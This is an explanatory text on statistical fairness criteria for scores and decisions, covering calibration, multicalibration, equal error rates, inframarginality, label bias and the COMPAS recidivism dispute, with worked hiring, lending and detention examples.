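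For such cases, *Fairness Through Awareness* proposed "fair affirmative action", which guarantees parity and keeps the distance condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. It matches members of the protected group to members of the rest of the population, keeping the total distance between matches as small as possible, and gives them the same chances as their matches. If people differ only in a single score, matching them by percentile is one way to minimize that distance, so the result resembles what the US Employment Service had done with its test scores. The paper is best known for individual fairness, but as *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out, it also contains this method for combining individual fairness with parity.

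### Choosing the distance

What the inequality requires depends on the distances someone supplies. If everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, any rule is fair, and if everyone is at distance 0, a rule is fair only if it gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues say that one of the most challenging parts of their approach is justifying the assumption that a suitable distance is available. Ideally, they would use a distance that reflects the truth about who is similar, but failing that, they would accept society's best approximation. That approximation should be public and open to revision, and a regulator or a civil rights organization might propose it.

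Asking experts to judge every pair of people is impractical, since 2,000 applicants form almost two million pairs. Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could estimate distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups may need human judgement. Those comparisons raise the old disputes about test bias again. Suppose the strongest applicant from a group with poor schools scores 650 on a test, while in a group with good schools the strongest applicant scores 750 and another scores 650. If the test measures what matters, the first applicant is most similar to the other applicant who scored 650. Dwork and colleagues describe a view behind affirmative action on which she is more like the one who scored 750, because unequal schooling has kept her from developing her potential. The two views give different distances, so a decision that is individually fair under one can be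 unfair under the other.

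## Calibration and predictive parity

Sufficiency requires that people with the same score or decision turn out equally well, whatever their group. Unlike statistical parity, it does not limit how many people a decision maker selects from each group. Early versions were Cleary's regression test for scores and Linn's condition for decisions. Researchers now mostly call the idea "calibration" or "predictive parity", but they use each name for more than one condition.

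### Four conditions with similar names

- Overall calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s. Of all the people with a score of 0.7, 70% have a positive outcome.
- Calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every group g. The 70% holds in each group separately.
- Sufficiency: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 2). The rate at each score is the same in both groups, but it need not equal the score.
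- Predictive parity at a threshold t: P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, G = 2). The PPVs are equal when everyone with a score of at least t gets a positive decision.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls sufficiency "calibration". *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses "predictive parity" to mean that both positive predictive values and false omission rates are equal across groups.

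A score can be calibrated overall but badly wrong for each group. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) imagine 100 people released from prison with a score of 0.8, of whom 80 reoffend. If 81 of them are men and 80 of those men reoffend, the score is too low for the men and far too high for the 19 women, none of whom do.

Sufficiency alone also allows a useless scale. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of a tool that reports one minus each person's true risk. The tool satisfies sufficiency even though the safest people get the highest scores. This is easy to fix by replacing each score with the outcome rate among the people who have it, which makes the scores calibrated within groups.

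A score can be calibrated within groups without being informative. In the hiring example with base rates of 50% and 20%, an employer could give everyone in group 1 a score of 0.5 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.2. These scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the employer choose between two members of the same group.

### How a threshold breaks predictive parity

Suppose the employer has a better test, which gives the 1,000 applicants in each group one of three scores:

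| Score | Group 1: applicants | Would succeed | Group 2: applicants | Would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 800 | 80 |

The test is calibrated within both groups. But if the employer hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, 460 of the 600 hires from group 1 succeed (77%), compared with 120 of the 200 from group 2 (60%). The rates differ because most hires from group 1 scored 0.9, while most from group 2 scored 0.5.

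If the employer hires only people with a score of 0.9, the PPV is 90% in both groups, but the FORs differ. In group 1, 23% of the rejected applicants would have succeeded, compared with 16% in group 2. The decisions fail sufficiency at either cutoff. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score with only two values is an exception. Using it as the decision gives equal PPVs, because everyone with a positive decision has the same score.

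### Measuring and repairing calibration

A model that reports scores to several decimal places may never give two people the same one. Researchers therefore sort people into bins, such as tenths of the population ranked by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of positive outcomes. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, define the calibration gap as the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among members of her group with that score:

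calibration gap = E | S − P(Y = 1 | S, G) |

The measured calibration gap depends on how scores are binned. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, while narrow bins contain few people. If the true rate is 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points in a bin of 100 people and about 2 points in a bin of 2,500. With 100 people per bin, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5 would differ from the observed rate by about 4 points on average. A minority group can therefore look worse calibrated than the majority just because it has fewer people.

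Wide bins can also create a difference between groups that is not in the underlying scores. If the hiring test reported both 0.5 and 0.9 as "high", 77% of the high scorers in group 1 would succeed, compared with 60% in group 2. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also describes the opposite problem. Using a different cutoff for each group's "high" category can make the categories look calibrated even though people with equal risk end up in different ones.

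If the score is miscalibrated, a developer can recalibrate it separately in each group. One method sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the outcome rate for that group and bin. Another, Platt scaling, fits a logistic regression that converts scores into probabilities. Both methods need enough outcome data from each group, and the user of the score has to know each person's group.

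This last requirement can be a legal problem. Recalibrating a hiring test by race or sex would probably violate the 1991 US ban on adjusting scores. Courts are less restricted. COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, does not take sex into account. In Broward County, Florida, more than 60% of men with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with fewer than 50% of women with the same score. Those women reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved of this in 2016 because it makes the estimates more accurate.

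### Calibration as a by-product of training

Most developers train a model to predict as accurately as possible, without any fairness constraint. Liu and colleagues showed that this tends to produce calibration within groups.

Suppose the people in group 2 to whom a model gives a score of 0.6 succeed 50% of the time. Lowering their score to 0.5 would reduce their average squared error, a standard measure of loss, by 0.1² = 0.01. Training that minimizes squared error will tend to make this change if the inputs reveal who is in group 2.

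The same reasoning gives a bound. Let L be the model's loss and L* the loss of the best possible score, which uses every feature and the person's group. Correcting all of the model's group-specific errors would reduce its loss by the average of their squares. No correction can bring the loss below L*, so that average is at most L − L*, and the calibration gap is at most √(L − L*). Liu and colleagues proved a more general version, which also covers sufficiency and the loss function used in logistic regression:

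gap ≤ 4 √((L − L*) ÷ κ)

Here κ is a constant that depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared error. For a single group, the bound is 2 √((L − L*) ÷ (κ × the group's share of the population)). This bound is five times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for one that makes up 25%. They also proved that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case, so halving the gap may require cutting the excess loss, L − L*, to a quarter.

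The excess loss is small if the model is flexible enough, is trained on enough data, and uses other features that roughly predict people's group whenever group matters for the outcome. COMPAS seems to fail the last condition for sex. The same failure may also help explain why a single regression line often overpredicted Black students' grades in studies like Cleary's, which used only a few predictors. Nobody can calculate L* from real data, so the theorem explains why calibration is common but can't be used to show that a particular model is calibrated.

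Liu and colleagues tested this on US census records for 48,842 people, training a logistic regression on 80% of the data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. When they left sex or race out of the inputs, calibration got only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the scores. The intervals also overlapped in most or all tenths for groups defined by age, education, working hours, or race and sex together. The sufficiency gap shrank with more training data, approaching zero for race, and grew when the model was restricted to fewer features. The shrinking gap is better evidence than the overlapping intervals, which can't rule out small differences.

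If ordinary training produces calibration, requiring it rarely forces a competent developer to change anything. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard of fairness only where one would expect unconstrained machine learning to be fair. This seems right, but calibration can still be worth checking because the check catches models that leave out an important variable, as COMPAS does with sex, and models with too little data on a small group.

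### Why a score should mean the same in every group

The argument for sufficiency is that a decision maker who knows a person's score should have no reason to ask about her group. If 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 succeed in each group, an employer has the same reason to hire any of them. If 80% succeed in one group and 60% in the other, an employer who knows this has a reason to discount the score for the second group. Some judges reportedly discount women's risk scores in this way.

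A decision maker who ignores the difference in risk between men and women with the same score will unintentionally apply unequal standards. Suppose preventing an offence does twice as much good as detaining a defendant does harm. It then makes sense to detain people whose chance of reoffending is at least 50%. Detaining everyone in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 would meet this standard for men, but it would also detain women whose risk is below 50%.

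I find this argument convincing for scores, but it doesn't apply to predictive parity. In the hiring table, applicants who score 0.5 have the same chance of success in either group, and the employer treats them all alike. The PPVs differ only because a larger share of group 1's hires scored far above the cutoff.

### Staying calibrated by ignoring information

The main objection is that a decision maker can keep a score calibrated and still exclude people who deserve a positive decision. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who mostly live in zip codes with high default rates. The bank bases its score only on zip code. The score is calibrated because Black and white applicants within each zip code default equally often, but the bank can use it to reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-default zip codes.

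Suppose 90% of applicants in the north of a city repay their loans and 60% of those in the south do, whatever their group. Of 1,000 applicants in group 1, 800 live in the north and 200 in the south. Of 1,000 in group 2, 100 live in the north and 900 in the south. The bank gives northerners a score of 0.9 and southerners 0.6, and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.75. The score is calibrated within both groups, yet the bank lends to 80% of group 1 and 10% of group 2.

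Suppose credit histories would show that half of the southerners in each group have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half only 30%. A bank that used these histories would lend to 900 people in group 1 and 550 in group 2. A bank that ignored the histories would turn away 100 creditworthy applicants from group 1 and 450 from group 2. It would also lose profit, which may discourage banks from doing this deliberately, but a careless bank could make the same mistake.

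Ignoring information can also help a group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, imagine that white and Black defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and that a rule detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. A malicious official who wants to release all white defendants gives each of them a score of 20%. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, and detains those at 40%. Both groups' scores are calibrated, and the threshold is the same for everyone.

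Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that an auditor can't tell from scores and outcomes alone whether someone designed a score to discriminate. The auditor also needs to know what information was available and whether the model used it.

### Multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed requiring calibration in a very large number of overlapping groups. They worried that a lender's algorithm might concentrate on profitable customers and give everyone in a poor community the same low score.

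Let C be a collection of groups, and let α be a small tolerance, such as 0.05. A score is α-calibrated on a group if, after leaving out at most a fraction α of its members, the remaining members with any given score v have an average true probability within α of v. The score is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every group in C. For example, C might contain every group defined by four attributes, such as "southerners under 30 with a steady job and no missed payments".

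The bank's zip-code score fails this test if C includes southerners with good credit histories, because they score 0.6 but repay 90% of the time.

The collection C can't include every possible group, because one possible group is the people who will repay, and calibration on that group would require perfect foresight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit C to groups that a computer could identify efficiently from the available data.

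Their algorithm corrects a score step by step:

1. Start with some score for everyone.
2. For each group in C and each range of scores, compare the average score with an estimate of the outcome rate.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift those people's scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group needs a correction.

In the bank example, the algorithm might first raise the scores of southerners with good histories from 0.6 to 0.9. The southerners still at 0.6 repay only 30% of the time, so it would then lower their scores to 0.3. Apart from sampling error, every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process has to end.

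Because each correction changes which people share a score, the algorithm keeps asking new questions of the same data and could end up fitting noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this by adding random noise to its estimates, a technique borrowed from research on data privacy. If every group in C makes up at least a share γ of the population, the number of people whose outcomes it needs is at most proportional to

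log(number of groups) ÷ (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this number, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. The basic algorithm has to check every group, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that finding a much faster method is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists think has no efficient solution in general. Faster methods exist for some simple collections of groups.

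Multicalibration reduces accuracy very little. One can turn any model into a multicalibrated score whose average squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds the original model's by less than 6α. If the corrections change the model's scores a lot, they make it more accurate. This is an advantage over statistical parity, which usually reduces accuracy when base rates differ.

Michael Kearns and colleagues independently extended statistical parity and error-rate parity to large collections of groups in a similar way. Some of Hébert-Johnson's co-authors later used the approach to develop criteria that fall between group fairness and the individual fairness proposed by Dwork and colleagues.

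Multicalibration is a good remedy when a bank ignores its own data, but it doesn't help if the bank never collects credit histories. It also takes outcomes as given, so if past discrimination has lowered a group's incomes and therefore its ability to repay, a multicalibrated score will accurately reflect that reduced ability.

### The most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency

Applying a threshold to a multicalibrated score can still produce positive predictive values and false omission rates that differ between groups. Benger and Ligett found the most accurate way to turn calibrated scores into decisions that equalize both rates across groups.

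The algorithm calculates every pair of PPV and FOR that a decision rule could achieve for each group. At a given selection rate, the best rule selects people from the highest score down and chooses at random among those at the cutoff score. Replacing some of these decisions with random ones moves both the PPV and the FOR toward the group's base rate, so less informative pairs are also possible. A rule satisfies sufficiency if both groups have the same pair. The most accurate shared pair always lies on the edge of the region where the two groups' achievable pairs overlap, so the algorithm searches along that edge.

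In the hiring table, the employer could hire everyone who scores 0.9, along with two thirds of the applicants who score 0.5 in group 1 and one ninth of those in group 2. The PPV would then be 80% and the FOR about 16% in both groups. The employer would make no more mistakes than with a cutoff of 0.5, because applicants who score 0.5 are as likely to fail as to succeed. But an applicant with that score would have a 67% chance of being hired in group 1 and an 11% chance in group 2, despite the same chance of success.

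Benger and Ligett tried the method on three datasets, one each for predicting loan repayment, reoffending within two years, and earning more than $50,000 in California. The ordinary rule predicts a positive outcome for anyone whose estimated probability is at least one half.

| Data | Groups | Accuracy, ordinary → sufficient | PPV, ordinary → sufficient | FOR, ordinary → sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
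| FICO credit scores | White / Black | 88.2% → 86.8% | 91% / 79% → 91% | 20% / 13% → 23% |
| COMPAS | White / Black | 66.3% → 65.6% | 66% / 68% → 64% | 33% / 36% → 33% |
| California incomes | Men / women | 81.9% → 81.7% | 80% / 76% → 78% | 17% / 14% → 15% |

The loss of accuracy is small, but the rules are hard to defend as fairer. With the credit scores, the false omission rate (the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid) rises in both groups. The rule raises the cutoff for Black applicants and refuses some who are more likely than not to repay. No cutoff produces the required pair of values for white applicants, so decisions about them have to be partly random. In the COMPAS data, the rule flags every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more, while the nearest cutoff for white defendants is 6.

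The method also depends on how well the scores are calibrated. Benger and Ligett proved that the differences in PPV and in FOR can each be up to twice the largest calibration error. In the California data, they recalibrated the scores for men and women separately, using 100 bins for each, and the remaining differences averaged about half a percentage point or less. With more than two groups, the range of possibilities shared by all the groups shrinks and may disappear.

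## Equal error rates

Error-rate parity requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups, while equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. For a score, the rates must match at every threshold. Cole argued for equal true positive rates in 1973, and Petersen and Novick paired them with equal false positive rates in 1976. Computer scientists mostly know the two criteria from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

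Equal opportunity addresses the complaint of people whom a lender or employer wrongly rejects. *CS 294*, a university course on fairness in machine learning, recommends it where people want the positive decision and false negatives do the main harm. In pretrial detention, equal FPRs address the complaint of defendants who were jailed but would have stayed out of trouble if released. In lending, they address a less sympathetic complaint, that people who won't repay have a harder time getting loans if they belong to one group rather than another. But wrongly accepted borrowers can also end up worse off, because a loan they can't repay brings fees and damages their credit record.

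A perfect predictor satisfies error-rate parity because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group. But it violates statistical parity whenever base rates differ between groups, which was one of Hardt and colleagues' main reasons for wanting a different criterion.

### How to equalize error rates

Hardt and colleagues' method takes a finished score and changes only how the decision maker uses it:

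1. For each group, calculate the FPR and TPR at every possible threshold, and plot each pair as a point, with the FPR on the horizontal axis. The points form the group's ROC curve. It runs from 0% on both axes, where nobody gets a positive decision, to 100% on both, where everybody does.
2. Add the points that randomization can reach. A decision maker who tosses a coin between two thresholds ends up halfway between their points. Each group therefore has a whole region of achievable pairs.
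3. Find where the groups' regions overlap. Every point in the overlap gives all groups the same error rates.
4. Pick the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss, given how much harm each kind of mistake does.
5. In each group, use the threshold, or the random mixture of thresholds, that produces this point.

Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy than equalized odds because it only requires the groups to have the same true positive rate. If the score is fine-grained, one threshold per group is enough, and no decisions need to be randomized.

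Take the hiring test that gives 1,000 applicants in each group a calibrated score of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Its ROC curves have these points:

| Cutoff | Group 1 FPR | Group 1 TPR | Group 2 FPR | Group 2 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 72% | 0.6% | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 92% | 10% | 60% |

With a common cutoff of 0.5, an applicant who would succeed has a 92% chance of being hired in group 1 and a 60% chance in group 2. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rates the two groups can share are a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 60%. Group 2 reaches these rates with the cutoff of 0.5. The test can do better than that in group 1, so the employer has to give up some accuracy there. One way is to hire, by lottery, about 78% of the group 1 applicants who score 0.9 and 19% of those who score 0.5. The employer then hires 300 of the 500 group 1 applicants who would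 succeed and 50 of the 500 who would not.

The employer now makes 410 mistakes instead of 340, with all the extra ones in group 1 and no change for group 2. If the employer wants only equal opportunity, it can hire five in six of the group 1 applicants who score 0.9 and nobody else from that group. That brings the total to about 393 mistakes and achieves parity entirely by turning away good applicants in group 1.

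Retraining the model would not necessarily help. Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting the best possible score in this way gives the best possible decisions under the criterion. If a score's error rates at every threshold are within d of the best score's, its adjusted decisions have an expected loss at most 2√2 × d higher than those best decisions, with losses scaled from 0 to 1. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) calls this adjustment a standard tool for equalizing error rates. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a milder variant that changes decisions only for people whose scores fall within a chosen interval, typically near the cutoff.

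### The credit-score experiment

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. The positive outcome was avoiding default, meaning not falling 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of avoiding default, which means it loses about 4.6 times as much on someone who defaults as it earns on someone who doesn't.

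| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Error-rate parity | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than others who would not default. Statistical parity reversed this. Error-rate parity cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, but the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group that was hardest to predict. The lender was also more cautious, which made loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people of every race.

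These percentages illustrate the criteria more than they estimate a real lender's losses. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account, partly because a higher default rate makes the difference between the criteria easier to see. People at the 82% mark have only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan.

Hardt and colleagues also argued that the criteria create better incentives. With one threshold for everyone, a small group whose repayment is hard to predict gets fewer of the loans it deserves, and the lender has little reason to fix this. Under equal opportunity, the lender must lower that group's threshold until its creditworthy members qualify as often as those in other groups. The lender pays for the extra defaults, but can reduce them by learning to predict better. The researchers described this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the group to the decision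 maker, much as Cole had wanted colleges to bear the consequences of the tests they chose.

### What equal error rates cost in Broward County

In pretrial detention, some of the harm falls on the public. Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured it by scoring a detention rule on the violent crime it prevents, minus a fixed penalty for each person it detains. If detaining someone is counted as a quarter as bad as a violent crime, the best rule without a fairness constraint detains everyone whose risk of committing a violent crime is at least 25%.

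They proved that the best rule with equal FPRs uses a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk members of a group while releasing riskier ones. A low-risk detainee is more likely to be someone who would not offend, so releasing one lowers the group's FPR by more than detaining a riskier person raises it. The court can therefore swap them, detain a few more high-risk people at the same FPR, and prevent more crime. Under statistical parity, the best rule also uses one threshold per group, but the values differ from those for equal FPRs. If detention rates must instead be equal across races among people with similar numbers of prior convictions, the thresholds depend on both race and prior convictions.

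The researchers then trained a model on records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County to predict rearrest for a violent offence within two years, without race as an input. Each rule had to detain 30% of defendants. With a single threshold, the court would detain 39% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among those not rearrested for violence, it would detain 31% of Black and 14% of white defendants.

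| Constraint | Thresholds | Detainees below the single threshold | Violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One for everyone | None | Baseline |
| Equal FPRs | One per race | 14% | 7% higher |
| Statistical parity | One per race | 17% | 9% higher |
| Equal detention by prior convictions | By race and prior convictions | 10% | 4% higher |

Under equal FPRs, then, 140 of every 1,000 people in jail would be people whom the single threshold would release, and 140 riskier people would go free in their place. Requiring equal TPRs as well could only make the outcome worse. These figures are a model's estimates, and the 140 jailed people include some just below the threshold as well as some far below it.

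*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports detention thresholds based on the same county's data. If the best single threshold is 25%, equal false positive rates require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text swaps the two races, which contradicts its own argument.) Statistical parity requires almost the same thresholds, 31% and 16%. Some white defendants are then detained at levels of risk too low to justify detention. The higher threshold for Black defendants leads to extra crime, and Black neighbourhoods suffer most of it if most violence happens within communities.

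Race-specific thresholds would also be hard to defend in court. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected US courts to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, because under such thresholds a judge could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. A 2019 Idaho bill that never passed would nevertheless have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

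### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

Error rates can differ between groups even when the score is unbiased and the same threshold applies to everyone. Suppose a judge knows every defendant's true risk of reoffending, which is either 10% or 40%, and detains everyone above 25%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants at 40% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Defendants at 10% risk | 500 | 800 |
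| Would not reoffend | 750 | 840 |
| Of these, in jail | 300 | 120 |
| FPR | 40% | 14% |
| TPR | 80% | 50% |

The judge treats equally risky people identically, but the false positive rate is nearly three times as high in group 1, because a larger share of its members who would not reoffend look risky. To lower group 1's rate to group 2's level, the judge would have to release about 320 of the group 1 defendants at 40% risk while detaining all 200 group 2 defendants at the same risk.

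Whether a judge applies the same standard to everyone depends on how the judge treats people right at the threshold, but error rates also depend on how many people are far from it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

FPRs can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk but different spreads, and a single threshold of 30% gave them different FPRs. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* proves that for almost every set of risk distributions, no optimal policy satisfies statistical parity or has equal FPRs. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a set drawn at random has probability zero of being one.

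Its best example is diabetes screening. If doctors should screen anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans, because Asian Americans have higher risks. Clinics can screen as many people as they like, so the groups are not competing for appointments. Equalizing the rates would mean skipping some patients who would benefit or screening some for whom it isn't worthwhile, and it is hard to see whom that would help.

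### Becker's outcome test

Researchers first encountered the problem when they tried to detect discrimination by people. A benchmark test compares how often lenders approve applicants from each group, but it can mislead if the lenders know something relevant that the researcher doesn't. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the outcomes of the decisions instead. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, lenders may be approving only exceptionally good minority applicants. Researchers later applied this outcome test to police searches. If searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

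The outcome test treats unequal PPVs as a sign of discrimination, so it fails for the same reason that a common threshold violates predictive parity. In an example from *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016), white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone whose chance exceeds 10% will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of those of Black drivers, although they apply the same standard to both.

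The test can even indicate discrimination against the wrong group. In another of their examples, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. These figures could arise if officers search red drivers at a 30% chance of guilt and blue drivers at 35%, which discriminates against red drivers. They could equally arise if the threshold for blue drivers is 25% and guilt is easier to judge among them, which discriminates against blue drivers.

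Simoiu and colleagues responded with a statistical model that estimates thresholds and risk distributions together, and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They found that inframarginality did make the outcome test's results misleading in practice, but their estimates depend on the shapes the model assumes for the distributions. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combined the two older tests in a simpler approach. If a group gets fewer loans and also repays them more often, it must face a higher threshold, provided the ratio of the two groups' risk distributions steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repayment increases. This condition held approximately in data on lending, bar exams, reoffending and police stops. Applied to 2.8 million stops in California, the combined test indicated widespread discrimination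 against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

Inframarginality is therefore a reason to interpret gaps carefully, and doesn't show that they are innocent.

### Replies to the objection

The risk distributions depend partly on what the decision maker chooses to measure, but the objection takes them as given. If a bank ignores credit histories and scores people only by zip code, a high false-negative rate in one group can reveal the problem. Better information moves people's estimated risks towards 0 or 1, where a common threshold produces few errors in any group. In simulations, *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found that the bias from inframarginality stayed close to the model's overall error rate.

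Discrimination can also shape the distributions. Simoiu and colleagues point out that innocent drivers who expect unfair treatment may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell apart from guilty ones. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* accepts that past social and economic discrimination helped produce the differences in reoffending, but argues that this doesn't make current estimates of risk inaccurate and that altering the scores may not lead to better policy. That argument works for a court deciding whom to detain now, but it is weaker for a lender or college, whose decisions can change a group's later prospects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves suggest that preferential lending to minorities might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth.

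The incentive argument is more doubtful for FPRs. In the Broward data, a model predicted violent reoffending about equally well for both races. It had a 76% chance of ranking a random Black defendant who would reoffend violently above a random Black defendant who would not, and the same chance for white defendants was 75%. The higher FPR for Black defendants therefore did not come from worse information about them. The researchers could equalize the FPRs by discarding information about Black defendants until the chance for them fell to 57%, barely better than guessing. A developer that only has to pass an audit might do this, although a court that cares about crime would not want to.

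An FPR can also fall without making anyone better off. Suppose police start arresting 250 more people in group 1 for minor drug offences, and the judge releases them all because they pose almost no risk. The same 300 people who would not reoffend are still in jail, but the group now includes 1,000 people who would not reoffend instead of 750, so its FPR drops from 40% to 30%.

Hardt and colleagues recommend treating a violation of error-rate parity as a reason to investigate, and do not claim that error rates can settle whether a score is fair. They constructed two lending situations in which scores, outcomes and groups have the same joint distribution. In one, the lender adds points for belonging to a group that repays more often. In the other, it looks only at wealth, which determines the chance of repayment but differs between groups. Both scores fail error-rate parity equally, yet many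 people would object only to the first.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce wrongful detention that don't require separate thresholds: collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision, which would make a false positive less harmful.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Measuring error-rate parity requires knowing each person's true outcome. When arrests are used as a proxy for crimes and police catch offenders from one group more often, the data have label bias.

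Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each group reoffend, and police arrest 200 of them in group 1 but only 100 in group 2. In both groups, a risk tool flags 80% of reoffenders, arrested or not, and 20% of everyone else, so it satisfies error-rate parity exactly. An auditor who relies on arrests will count flagged reoffenders who weren't caught as false positives. The measured false positive rate is 220 out of 800 in group 1, or 27.5%, and 300 out of 900 in group 2, or about 33%. To close this apparent gap, a court would have to detain more people from the heavily policed group or fewer from the other.

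The opposite mistake is also possible. A tool that perfectly predicted arrests would pass the audit with no errors in either group, but it would flag two thirds of the reoffenders in group 1 and only one third in group 2. A perfect predictor of the label always satisfies the criterion, which is an advantage only if the label is accurate.

More data of the same kind cannot fix this. Hardt and colleagues advise choosing a reliable outcome, and developers of risk tools often predict arrests for violence because police probably record serious crime more evenly than drug use. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matches victims' reports and offenders' self-reports. That evidence makes their Broward estimates more credible than estimates for all arrests would be, though it can't rule out bias in a particular county.

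## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When base rates differ, a score generally can't be calibrated within groups and also have equal error rates. Darlington proved a version of this for correlations in 1971, but the conflict became widely known through a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Critics showed that its error rates differed for Black and white defendants, while defenders showed that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Within months, researchers proved that no realistic tool could have met both criteria.

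### What ProPublica found

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, used to help decide whom to release before trial, and had searched court and jail records for new arrests in the two years after each defendant was scored. They counted any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

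The table covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, the 6,150 people Chouldechova later studied. The counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Flagged" means a score of 5 or more, and "reoffended" means a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
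| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it missed 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica argued that a tool can be useful to judges and still look very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

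### The replies

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, argued in response that the tool should be judged by how often its predictions come true, which means reading the confusion table by decision instead of by outcome. Among flagged defendants, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity. Chance alone could produce a gap of about that size in a sample like this.

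Northpointe's case is weaker for the defendants COMPAS did not flag. Among them, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But a category as wide as "low" can produce such a gap even if the scores are calibrated.

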